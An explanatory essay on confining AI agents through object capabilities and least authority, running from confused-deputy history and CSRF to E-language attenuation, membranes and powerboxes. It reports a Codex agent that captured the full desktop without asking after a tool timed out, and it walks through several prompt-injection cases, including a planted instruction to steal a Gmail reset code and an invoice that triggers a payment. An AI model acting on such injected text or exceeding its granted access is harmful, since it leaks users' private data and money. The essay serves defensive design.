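# Limiting what AI agents can see with object capabilities and least authority

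## How agents come to see more than their task needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, running code or operating a screen. Many people run agents on the machines and accounts they use themselves, where the material for one task sits next to everything else they keep. An agent's mandate is the task a person gives it, including any limits the person had in mind. An incidental observation is any information the agent receives that its mandate does not require, whether or not the agent looked for it.

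Object capabilities are a much older idea from computer security. In a system built on them, a program can reach a file, a device or another program only if it holds a reference to it. The program can get that reference only by creating the object itself or by receiving the reference from a program that already has it. Under the companion principle of least authority, each part of a system should hold only the authority its current job needs. Together, the two would give an agent asked to answer one email access to that email and very little else on the machine.

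### What enters an agent's context

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot open a file or capture a screen itself, so a surrounding program does this for it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its desktop-control feature, describes how this works as a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a click at certain coordinates or a request for a screenshot. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation (an image for a screenshot, printed text for a command) and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

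Engineers call everything the model receives in one such request its context. Web pages, email bodies and command output all enter the context the same way, and no step in the basic loop separates what the task needs from the rest. The screenshot tool takes no parameters and returns the full display. In Anthropic's sample code, each result also stays in the conversation and is sent again with every later request.

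The strongest models run on their makers' servers, so a copy of whatever an agent reads normally leaves the machine. Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by computer use* tells commercial customers that computer use collects screenshots of the display. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product now withdrawn, screenshots stayed in a user's history until the user deleted them, and erasure then took up to 90 days. The page adds that a limited number of staff and contractors could open them for purposes such as investigating abuse. Sometimes an agent copies the screen even when it has no task. OpenAI's coding agent Codex gained a feature called Chronicle in April 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* reported that it periodically captured the display and sent the images to OpenAI for processing.

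Running a second model on the user's own machine does little to limit what a remote model sees if the remote model stays in charge. *AgBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on personal devices, identified 527 sensitive items in its task instructions and files, including credentials and personal records, and then searched for them in what the cloud agents received. When a cloud agent directed the work and a local agent assisted, exposure fell by only 5 to 9 percentage points. When the local agent led, exposure on one machine ranged from 0% to 22% of the items, though some of that drop may come from tasks that failed before sharing anything. The count of exposed items includes those the tasks needed, so it gives only an upper bound on unnecessary exposure.

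### Opening a file by name and receiving an open file

On an ordinary desktop system, a program can generally read whatever the user who started it can read. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses Solitaire as an example. The game only needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and write one score file, but it runs with all the permissions of the player's account, so it could also search the player's email. Phones and some newer desktop systems now restrict what applications can access, but a program started from a command line still generally runs with the user's full permissions.

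The same authors compare two Unix commands that do one job:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The commands `cp a.txt b.txt` and `cat < a.txt > b.txt` both copy the first file into the second. With `cp`, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) passes the two file names along as text, and `cp` asks the operating system to open those files. This only works if `cp` already has the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the shell opens the two files itself and passes them on already open, so `cat` needs no right to open anything. On a standard Unix system both programs run with the user's full authority, as Miller and colleagues point out, but `cat` could still copy the file if it lost access to the file system, whereas `cp` could not.

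A program's authority is everything it can read or affect, directly or through other programs. Indirect authority is easy to overlook. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic's help page for its consumer desktop agent, warns that clicking a link in a permitted mail program may open Chrome even if the user never gave the agent permission to use it. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of the agent's view but cannot stop the link from opening.

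An access control list is a list, kept with a resource, of who may use it. In practice the entries are user accounts or groups of accounts. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains that individual running programs come and go too quickly for anyone to keep a list of them up to date. An agent running under a person's account therefore passes every check the person would pass.

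`cp` relies on what the same paper calls ambient authority, which is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The program names a file, and the system opens it or refuses depending on the account the program runs under. The program never presents anything that entitles it to that particular file. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone it deems worthy. The open file that `cat` receives is close to being a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and permits its use. (In writing about AI, the word usually means a model's skill.) *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described a capability as an "unforgeable ticket". Least privilege is an older name for least authority, and the literature often uses it.

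People usually run agents the way they run `cp`. The agent receives words, and to act on them it needs the right to open anything they might refer to.

### A reply to one email

Suppose a user tells a desktop agent to reply to Priya's email and say that Thursday works. The mail program is open beside a browser window with a tab logged in to the user's bank, and the monitor has a camera. While the agent is working, a notification pops up with a six-digit verification code for another account.

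| On the desktop | What the agent can observe under ordinary account permissions | What the reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Every message in every folder, with attachments and contacts | Priya's message, perhaps the earlier ones in the thread |
| Files | Everything in the user's own folders | Nothing |
| Bank tab | Balances, payments, and any other page the session opens | Nothing |
| Notification | The code, for as long as it is on the screen | Nothing |
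| Camera | The room, once a program opens the device (some systems ask the user first) | Nothing |

The right-hand column depends on the exact words of the request. If the user had written "tell her whether Thursday works", the agent would have needed the calendar. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about phones in *CAPED*. An agent that has to send a beach photo to Bob needs the photo and Bob's contact entry, but it also sees message previews, other contacts and other pictures that happen to be on the same screen. They call this incidental visual privacy exposure, and they stress that the same thumbnail can be necessary for one task and incidental to another.

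How much of the middle column reaches the model depends on the route the agent takes. Anthropic's desktop agent first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then a browser, and finally the screen. Anthropic says it chose this order for speed and reliability, but the order also runs roughly from the route that shows the agent least to the one that shows it most. Through a connector, the agent may be able to search the whole mailbox, but it does not see the bank tab or the notification. In the browser, it receives images of the tabs it is working in. When it uses the screen, it can receive anything visible there or in the applications the user has approved, and Anthropic states that no sandbox separates the agent from those applications.

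The bank tab, the notification and the outgoing reply call for different remedies. The agent has no reason to open the bank tab, but nothing prevents it. The verification code arrives unrequested on a screen the agent needs to look at to use the mail program. The reply could pass on a sentence from some other message in the mailbox. Logging out of the bank wouldn't stop the notifications, and hiding them wouldn't keep that sentence out of the reply. Limiting what a program can release after it has read something is an old problem, which Saltzer and Schroeder listed as confinement.

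In one reported incident, an agent had access to more than its task needed and also received information it had not asked for. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a Codex session in which the tool for capturing a single page timed out. Codex then took a screenshot of the full desktop without asking, and the image, which showed an unrelated private browser window, went into the transcript. This is one user's account, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is accurate, the fallback worked because Codex already had authority to capture the entire screen, without anyone having had to decide that it should.

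### Harm from reading alone

The agent can compromise privacy even if it sends Priya a correct reply and changes nothing else. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines privacy as a person's ability to decide whether, when and to whom information is released. The user in the example made no such decision about the bank balance, and the people whose messages are in the mailbox made none about those messages. It is also usually much harder to take back a copy on a provider's server than to undo a mistaken edit.

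Some information is dangerous simply because it can be read. For example, anyone who learns a verification code before it expires can use it, so reading the code is close to gaining authority over the account it protects.

What an agent reads can also change what it does. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. OpenAI's help page gives the example of an agent that checks the user's calendar and email, then looks for a restaurant and finds a planted comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack that worked on OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browser agent. A doctored page on the code-sharing site GitHub led the agent to a site where the user was already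 logged in. There the agent copied personal details from the settings page, without changing any of the user's data, and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page, which captured them at once.

Such instructions are hard to filter out because agents sometimes need to act on what they read. An agent asked to summarise a problem report may learn from it that the problem depends on another one, and reasonably read that report too. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but an agent often cannot establish where an instruction came from. Vendors have nevertheless made progress. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a success rate below 0.08% for attacks on its browser agent, in internal tests that combine techniques known to be effective. Attackers can still look for new techniques,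 which those tests do not cover. The figure also has no bearing on the verification code in the example, which the agent would read even without an attacker.

### Nobody writes the policy

To apply least authority, somebody has to state what the job needs. On an Android phone, the app's developer does this by picking permissions from a list. The app does a fixed set of things, and an outsider can inspect its code to check whether it needs those permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents have no equivalent. There is no particular program to inspect, because one model stands for all the programs it might carry out on request. No developer knows the task in advance, and the user who types the request may know nothing about security. The usual result, they find, is that an agent has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the present task calls for them.

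Suppose a user of GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss problems, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but would block the rest of GitLab and the rest of the browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent's context contains text from the page, which an attacker may have written. Clearing the context and writing a new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it had learned. Writing the new policy with that text still in the context gives the attacker a chance to influence it.

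Agents that operate a screen are also hard to restrict, because they act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicking at certain coordinates applies the same way whether the click lands in a mail program or a banking program.

A strong reason to limit what an agent reads, instead of letting it read freely and checking what it sends, is that such checks require knowing which inputs each output drew on. Christodorescu and colleagues report that nobody can yet trace this through a language model, so the safe assumption is that any input may have affected any output. Once the bank balance and Priya's message are in the same context, a strict checker would have to treat the reply to Priya as bank data.

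Much of that work currently falls to the user. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts and, on its desktop page, closing sensitive files and applications first. For the one-line email reply to Priya, the user would have to log out of the bank, silence notifications and cover the camera.

Miller and colleagues wrote in 2005 that one can tell how much authority is adequate only when somebody makes a request, so a fixed list drawn up at launch will grant too much or too little. The shell solves this for the `cat` command by using the user's authority to open the two named files before `cat` starts. For "reply to Priya's email", the model itself normally works out what the words refer to, and it does so by searching the mailbox.

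## How a program is led to misuse its own access

An agent answering Priya's email has to match words to particular messages and files, and some of those words come from people other than its user. Ordinary programs had the same problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, because that person's request misdirected the program.

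*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the problem after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

### The compiler and the billing file

1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could add the name of a file to receive debugging output.
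2. The compiler also recorded which language features people used. It wrote these statistics to `(SYSX)STAT`, a name fixed in its own code.
3. To make that possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.
4. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it as the debugging file.
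5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for output. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and opened the file. Debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had both the access of whoever ran it and the licence Tymshare had given it. It needed the user's access to write the debugging file and the licence to write the statistics, but when it asked to open a file, it had no way to specify which one it was relying on. The request that destroyed the billing records used the licence to open a file the user had named.

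Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. Rejecting only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the code for debugging output had been correct and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence, although nobody had changed it.

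Tymshare then added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler specify whose authority a request relied on. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would now fail. This repaired the compiler, but some applications needed more than two hats, and the system had kinds of authority that did not concern files. Narrowing the compiler's licence to cover only STAT would not have been enough either, because a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics.

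*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let Priv(X) be the set of pairs (o, r) such that X may perform operation r on object o. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a pair (o, r) for which:

- (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
- (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
- U sends D a request
- D performs r on o as a consequence of that request

Writing to BILL meets all four conditions of the definition, but so does writing to STAT, which Tymshare wanted the compiler to do on every run. The user has no right to write to STAT, the compiler does, and the user's run causes the write. The definition leaves out who chose the file. Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, includes it in a one-line version in Miller's mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This version covers the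 write to BILL, which the user designated, but not the write to STAT, which the compiler's own code designates.

### A version that only reads

The same fault can disclose a file instead of destroying it. Suppose the licence had also let the compiler read files in SYSX, and a user gave it `(SYSX)BILL` as the source code to translate. The compiler would open the file under the licence, fail to translate the billing records, and show them to the user in an error listing that quotes every line it could not translate. Because no file would change, Tymshare would be less likely to notice the disclosure than the loss of a file.

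*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an AI agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query and answers. Checking the employee's identity would not help, because the employee is not impersonating anyone. According to the framework, the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own. The agent could check what each employee may see, but Karp warns that letting a program know its requesters' permissions can itself violate policy or even the law.

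Running the query also discloses the salaries to the agent itself, a kind of disclosure that did not occur with Hardy's compiler. Even if the agent then decides that the employee should not see the salaries, they are already in its context.

### Separating the name from the permission

In their 2003 paper on capability myths, Miller and colleagues trace this misuse to access control lists. These lists keep permissions with the file, so a program has to refer to the file by a name that carries no permissions. A capability combines the reference with the permissions, a property they call "no designation without authority", and they argue that no access-control-list system can have it.

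They also warn that removing ambient authority does not guarantee safety. Suppose the compiler has two keys, one from Tymshare for its own records and one from the user for the debugging file. If it tries each key until one opens the file the user named, it will make the same mistake as before. It has to keep track of what each key is for. This is much easier when a reference is both name and permission, because a user can designate a file only by handing over the key to it.

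*ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) argues that access control lists cannot support correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the necessary information is lost as one message leads to another. In Hardy's story, the user sends a message to the compiler, which then sends its own message to the operating system. Nothing in that second message shows who picked the file. Habitat Chronicles (2017) describes the same gap when a user saves a document in Word. The operating system checks whether the user may write to the file, but it cannot tell whether the user asked for this particular write. The result is usually right because the program is usually doing what the user wants.

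The operating system could try to inspect the whole chain of callers. In an email that van Kesteren (2009) quoted, Close objected that this fails in a web browser, which distinguishes callers only by the site they came from. Small programs by different authors can run in the same page, and the browser treats them all as coming from the same site.

Not everyone accepts the capability camp's account. In a 2015 mailing-list thread, *Do capabilities work?*, a critic praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but called it a polemic that "cheats a bit" because it answers objections by adding extensions to the basic model and picks examples that suit capabilities. The critic instead attributed the confused deputy to an ambiguity of timing in access control lists, and another participant flatly disagreed. Timing does matter to some extent, since the request for BILL would have failed if the operating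 system had used only the user's authority to open the debugging file before the compiler started. But the hat-switching call fixed the same request without changing the timing, so mixing two authorities looks like the better explanation.

### Passing the file itself

In Hardy's capability version, the compiler has a reference to the statistics file from the start. The user passes it a second reference, to the file for debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through its own reference and debugging output through the user's, and it never uses the operating system to look up a file by name. A user without access to BILL has no reference to BILL to pass, and typing the name does nothing. A badly written compiler could still send debugging output to the statistics file, but no user could cause this by choosing a file name.

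Hardy had feared that references would fill most of the system's storage. In practice the capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because references replaced many separate mechanisms. (Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built one of these systems, KeyKOS.)

Real compilers are more complicated, because source code often refers to other files by name. Names in text are harmless if they can resolve only to things the requester supplied. In Miller's thread, Matt Rice imagines a simple compiler that takes a table pairing file names with their contents. The source code can then mention any name, but the compiler can find only what the user put in the table.

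### Requests that another website causes

When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with later requests to that site. The cookie shows that a request came from a logged-in browser, but it doesn't show who caused the request.

Cross-site request forgery makes a browser misuse its user's login. Suppose a user who is logged in to a bank opens a page on another site. The page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank's payment service and a script that submits it. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank finds a valid login and makes the payment. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for both the user and every site whose pages it displays, and it cannot specify which of them a request is for. Here, it uses the authority of the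 user's login to send a request to an address that the attacker's page supplied.

Banks usually defend against this by putting an unguessable secret in their own payment form and rejecting any submission without it. The attacker can copy the address but not the secret. Waterken proposes putting such secrets into the addresses of sensitive pages, so that knowing the address gives access. This would also stop clickjacking, in which an attacker lays a bank's page invisibly over a game so that the user's clicks land on the bank's buttons. The scheme needs no change to web protocols, but anyone who gets a copy of the address also gets access.

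Careless design can bring the fault back. During a 2009 debate over a browser mechanism for requests without automatic credentials, Jonas Sicking pointed out that programmers often route all their requests through a single library, which could add the secret token to each one, just as the browser does with cookies. Close (2009) agreed that the mechanism alone could not prevent this. The draft standard Close was defending advised designers to avoid permissions such as "apply delete permission to any identifier in this request" and to name the particular resource instead.

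Cookies remain in wide use despite all this. Their 2011 standard, Barth's *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, has a security section headed "Ambient Authority". The draft meant to replace it, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), acknowledges that cookies have many historical flaws.

Cross-site request forgery mostly lets an attacker trigger actions rather than read data, because browsers normally prevent the attacker's page from reading the target site's response. An agent that operates the browser removes this protection because it reads pages from both sites into one context. The attack on OpenAI's Operator relied on this.

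### The Model Context Protocol's warning

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside services through programs called MCP servers. Its *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem that can arise when an MCP server acts as a proxy between many client applications and an outside service, such as a calendar. The proxy uses the same ID with the calendar service for every client.

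1. A user connects a legitimate client through the proxy and approves access to the calendar. The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser recording approval for the proxy's ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives an address under the attacker's control as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that requests access for the new client, and the user clicks it.
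4. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. An authorisation code goes to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for an access token and can now use the calendar as that user.

The user approved one client, but the cookie recorded the approval under an ID that all clients share. The guidance therefore requires the proxy to get the user's consent for each client before it contacts the calendar service, and to check that the return address exactly matches the registered one. MCP's July 2026 version deprecated the automatic registration that step 2 depends on, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to another service, which might wrongly treat the token as proof that the server checked the request.

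This attack does not involve a language model. A proxy could comply with all of these rules and still serve an agent that follows an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation.

### What changes when the deputy is a language model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists differences between an agent and the classic operating-system case. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and other agents. The attacker's request arrives inside an email or document, whereas Hardy's user had to give the compiler a file name directly.

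In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that its own job was only to read. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment succeeds. Capabilities could stop this if the finance agent had no standing right to pay and each request had to include a reference to a payment authority. The first agent would have no such reference to pass on, because it received only the right to read the inbox.

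*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the destination account, are authorised. (Mellafe Zuvic calls limiting the tools "capability gating", but a list of tools is not a set of capabilities in the object-capability sense, which are unforgeable references.) In a test with a simulated shop, a fixed model output contained a call to change the payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal process carried it out. A checker called ScopeGate rejected the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had written in advance. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls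 from an attacking model that was given the reasons its earlier calls had failed.

An object-capability design would give the agent a payout tool with the merchant's account fixed in it, so the model couldn't choose the account. Either approach works when the operator knows the right account beforehand. If the task is to pay whoever is listed on an invoice, the account has to come from the invoice, and a forged invoice can list the wrong one.

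A language model produces only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference the way a program in a capability system can. Instead, the program around the model can keep the real references in a table and let the model choose them by labels such as "message 1". If the table has no second entry, writing "message 2" gives the model no access. The labels should carry no authority, because text in the model's context can end up in logs or outgoing messages. Model Context Protocol applies this rule to the identifiers that servers use to track work in progress, such as a shopping cart. A server must not treat possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling.

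Even with a perfect table, the model chooses which reference to use. Suppose the user asks the agent to tell Priya whether Thursday works, and the agent gets a reference to the calendar and another for replying to Priya. Her email says, "Please paste in all your appointments this week so I can find another time." The agent needs both references for its task, but it can also use them to do what she asks. If it does, Priya sees the week's appointments without ever receiving a reference to the calendar. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this situation as one in which the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

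This resembles the compiler that tries all the keys on its ring, except that the model picks a key because of a sentence it has read. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On Access Control, Capabilities, Their Equivalence, and Confused Deputy Attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. In *Confused deputy*, a discussion among capability designers, one participant says that a deputy is safe if it designates things only by capability, but that many normal programs cannot meet this condition. The participant also gives a looser test, which a program passes if it does not combine references to gain access that none of them gives separately. The agent with Priya's email passes this test, since each reference does only what it always did, but it can still leak the calendar. The test suits ordinary code because the programmer decided in advance which data goes where.

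For the same reason, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". The article argues that a programmer can repair Hardy's compiler, but models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data, so developers should limit the damage by other means. Models vary widely in how often they attempt unauthorised calls. Among the 27 that Mellafe Zuvic reports on, the cheaper ones did so in 60% of trials on average and the flagship models in 19%, with one flagship making none. A low rate makes an attack less likely to work, but it does not limit what a successful attack can reach.

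David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an agent that has read Priya's email could not open the calendar, because Priya can't. It would have to look up Thursday before reading the email. But the agent would keep what it had already read, so if it had looked at the whole week, it could still be led to reveal the whole week's entries.

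### One task for each instance

A capability designer can reply that the agent should never have had access to the whole week's calendar. Miller and colleagues note that capability systems give each running instance of a program its own authority. The same model could therefore run as a new instance for every task, with an empty context and only that task's references. To reply to Priya, the instance would get her message, a way to answer only her, and a calendar reference that reports only whether Thursday is free. If her email then asked for the week's appointments, the agent could not look them up, and any it listed would be invented.

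Karp says in Miller's thread that least privilege has nothing to do with the confused deputy. That is true of Hardy's compiler, which could have been tricked into wiping STAT even if it had been allowed to write only that file. There is more reason to rely on narrow grants with a language model, because no one can yet guarantee that it will use each reference only for its intended purpose. The remaining protection is to make sure that no combination of its references can do much harm.

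How well this works depends on the task. "Answer anything urgent in my inbox" is a single request, but it covers messages from dozens of people who have no right to read one another's mail. A separate instance could handle each conversation, with access to that conversation alone. That stops working when the user wants to arrange a meeting between Priya and a colleague who has explained in confidence why Thursday is impossible. Some instance has to read both people's messages and write to both, and its references cannot restrict which of the colleague's sentences it repeats to Priya.

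## References as the only way to reach anything: the object-capability model and E

Giving every task a fresh agent instance, with references for that task alone, helps only if the instance cannot get references any other way. The object-capability model is a short set of rules that closes off the other ways. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) states the rules in full and illustrates them in E, a programming language designed around them.

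In this model, a running system consists entirely of objects. An ordinary object combines code with a private store of references to other objects. It can affect another object only by sending it a message, and it can send messages only to objects it holds references to. A message names an operation, such as `read`, and can carry references and data. Data, such as numbers and text, gives information but no access. Miller defines a capability as a reference to anything other than data.

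### Four ways to get a reference

An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- Initial conditions: it already held the reference when the system started.
- Parenthood: it created the other object, and at that moment it holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: its creator built it with a copy of a reference that the creator already held.
- Introduction: a third object, which held references to both of them, sent it the reference in a message.

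Answers to an object's own messages count as introductions. In Miller's account, the caller creates a small object to receive the answer and sends a reference to it with the message. The recipient answers through that reference, and the answer may carry references too.

Guessing does not work, because no operation in the model turns a name or a number into a reference.

### Why separate groups stay separate

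Suppose a machine contains five objects, with an arrow for each reference:

```
agent ---> thread ---> mailbox

browser ---> bank
```

Under the rules, `agent` can never obtain a reference to `bank`, because no single step can connect their two groups. If `agent` creates an object, that object joins the upper group, since `agent` can endow it only with references it already has, and those all lead to the upper group. An introduction adds an arrow between two objects, but the sender already held references to both, so all three were in one group beforehand. Dropping a reference can split a group but never joins two. No sequence of these steps can therefore connect the groups, whatever code the objects contain. Miller calls this "only connectivity begets connectivity".

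This argument doesn't require anyone to read the code of `agent` or predict what it will do, which is a considerable advantage when a language model chooses the actions of `agent`.

On a real machine, some program starts all the others. If that program is an object `desktop` with references to `agent` and `browser`, it joins them into one group. `agent` still cannot reach the bank unless `desktop` introduces the two sides, so a person checking the machine has to study `desktop` but can ignore the agent's code. `desktop` is now part of the trusted base, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

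The argument covers only what happens inside the system. Miller models cameras, screens and network connections as devices connected to an outside world that the rules do not describe. If `agent` held a reference to a camera facing the monitor, `agent` could read the bank balance off the screen without any reference to `bank`. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* also leaves out covert channels, where one program signals another through side effects such as how long an operation takes.

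### From a 1966 design to E

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published the original capability design in 1966, in a paper on computers that run many programs at once. Miller and Shapiro argue that the 1966 design contained everything needed to limit and revoke access, though later researchers repeatedly claimed to have proved otherwise. By 1973 several people had noticed that capabilities in an operating system behave like references between objects in a programming language.

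Many object-oriented languages therefore come close to the model without being designed for it, but depart from it in a few places. C++ lets a program convert an integer into a reference, so code can forge one. Java and Smalltalk have shared mutable variables, through which two objects with no path between them can exchange references. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, prevents this by making shared variables constant and allowing them to hold only immutable data.

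E grew out of work at Electric Communities, which released it as open source when the company's business plans changed. Miller and an online community continued to develop it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a security review of E and of a desktop system written in it. E uses cryptography to extend references across networks, though Miller and Shapiro say the guarantees are somewhat weaker there than on one machine.

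### Lending part of a mailbox

Attenuation means wrapping a capability in another that allows less. In E this takes no special policy language, because the wrapper is just another object. The following pseudocode, in the style of E, builds a view of a single email thread:

```
def makeThreadView(mailbox, threadId, person) {
  def view {
    to read() {
      return mailbox.thread(threadId).sharedWith(person).asText()
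    }
    to reply(text :String) {
      mailbox.send(person, threadId, text)
    }
  }
  return view
}
```

Each `to` defines a message that `view` accepts. A trusted program calls `makeThreadView` with the real mailbox, the thread and Priya's address, then gives the agent only the resulting `view`. The agent can read the thread and send Priya text, but it cannot list folders or write to anyone else, because `view` has no such operations and keeps its reference to `mailbox` private. The `:String` check makes `reply` accept only text, so the agent cannot attach a file.

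The call to `sharedWith` prevents a less obvious leak by returning only messages that Priya sent or received. Many mail programs put a forwarded copy in the same thread as the original, so the thread might include a remark about Priya that the user sent to a colleague.

A reference in the object-capability model gives permanent access to whatever it designates. To lend access for a limited time, a program can hand out a forwarder and keep a switch for it:

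```
def makeRevocable(target) {
  var live := true
  def forwarder {
    match [verb, args] {
      if (!live) { throw("revoked") }
      return E.call(target, verb, args)
    }
  }
  def offSwitch {
    to revoke() { live := false }
  }
  return [forwarder, offSwitch]
}
```

The `match` clause catches any message, so the same code works for a mailbox, a file or a printer. While `live` is true, the forwarder sends each message to the target and returns the answer. The trusted program gives the forwarder to the agent and calls `offSwitch.revoke()` once the reply has gone out. If the agent has passed the forwarder to a helper program, the helper loses access too. Redell described this arrangement in 1974, and it is often called a caretaker in the literature.

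A forwarder fails if the target returns other references. Suppose a programmer had written `read` to return message objects instead of text, and each message object accepted a `getFolder` message. The agent could get Priya's message, send it `getFolder`, and receive a direct reference to the whole inbox. That reference bypasses the forwarder, so it would still work after the trusted program called `revoke`.

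Miller's remedy is a membrane, which wraps everything that passes through it:

```
def makeMembrane(target) {
  var live := true
  def wrap(x) {
    if (isData(x)) { return x }
    def wrapper {
      match [verb, args] {
        if (!live) { throw("revoked") }
        return wrap(E.call(x, verb, map(wrap, args)))
      }
    }
    return wrapper
  }
  def offSwitch { to revoke() { live := false } }
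  return [wrap(target), offSwitch]
}
```

When the agent sends `getFolder`, it now receives a wrapper around the folder. Anything it obtains through the folder is also wrapped, and one switch disables all the wrappers. The membrane wraps arguments too, so the mailbox code cannot get a direct reference to anything on the agent's side.

Until someone uses the switch, though, this membrane lets the agent read the entire folder. To keep the agent out of the folder, the programmer has to add a rule to the wrapper, such as one that refuses `getFolder`, or return only text, as `makeThreadView` does.

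### When the user's choice is the grant

Someone still has to decide which thread or file an agent gets, and asking the user to approve each access works badly. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) notes that people soon learn to click "yes" without thinking, and that many requests concern internal details they can't judge.

Users already pick documents in Word's file dialog, so the essay suggests that the operating system could open the chosen file and hand it to Word, as the shell does for `cat`. Word would then need no general access to the disk, and the user would notice no difference.

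Capability designers call the component that does this a powerbox:

```
def makePowerbox(allFiles, display) {
  def powerbox {
    to requestFile() {
      def chosen := display.letUserPick(allFiles)
      return allFiles.open(chosen)
    }
  }
  return powerbox
}
```

A program that holds `powerbox` can bring up a file dialog, but it cannot see the list of files or choose one. It receives one open file, and the user's click both selects that file and grants access to it.

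CapDesk, a desktop system that Marc Stiegler wrote in E, worked this way throughout. An application started with an installation endowment of the files it needed on every run, such as fonts and libraries. It got access to a document only when the user opened that document.

At Hewlett-Packard, Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) applied the idea to ordinary Windows XP applications in *Polaris*. Polaris ran each protected application in a restricted user account with very few permissions. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file to a folder the account could access, started Excel there, and kept the copy and the original synchronized. If the user later chose File Open, Polaris detected the dialog and replaced it with its own powerbox. Excel ran unmodified and could not read the user's other files.

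Windows accounts are not object capabilities, so Polaris only approximated the model. It also left network access open, so a virus in Excel could still send the open spreadsheet to an outsider. The evidence that Polaris worked in practice comes from its developers. About 25 people at Hewlett-Packard and some outside used the first version. Most barely noticed it, and one executive used it for several days before learning that it was there. Several users ran viruses in protected applications and came to no harm. These results are encouraging about convenience, but the pilot was small and had no comparison group.

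### Priya's email again

Suppose the mail program has a button marked "Reply with agent". The user opens Priya's message, clicks the button and types "say that Thursday works". The click designates the thread, so a trusted part of the mail program can build the thread view and wrap it in a revocable forwarder. It can then start a new agent instance with that forwarder as its only reference to anything on the desktop.

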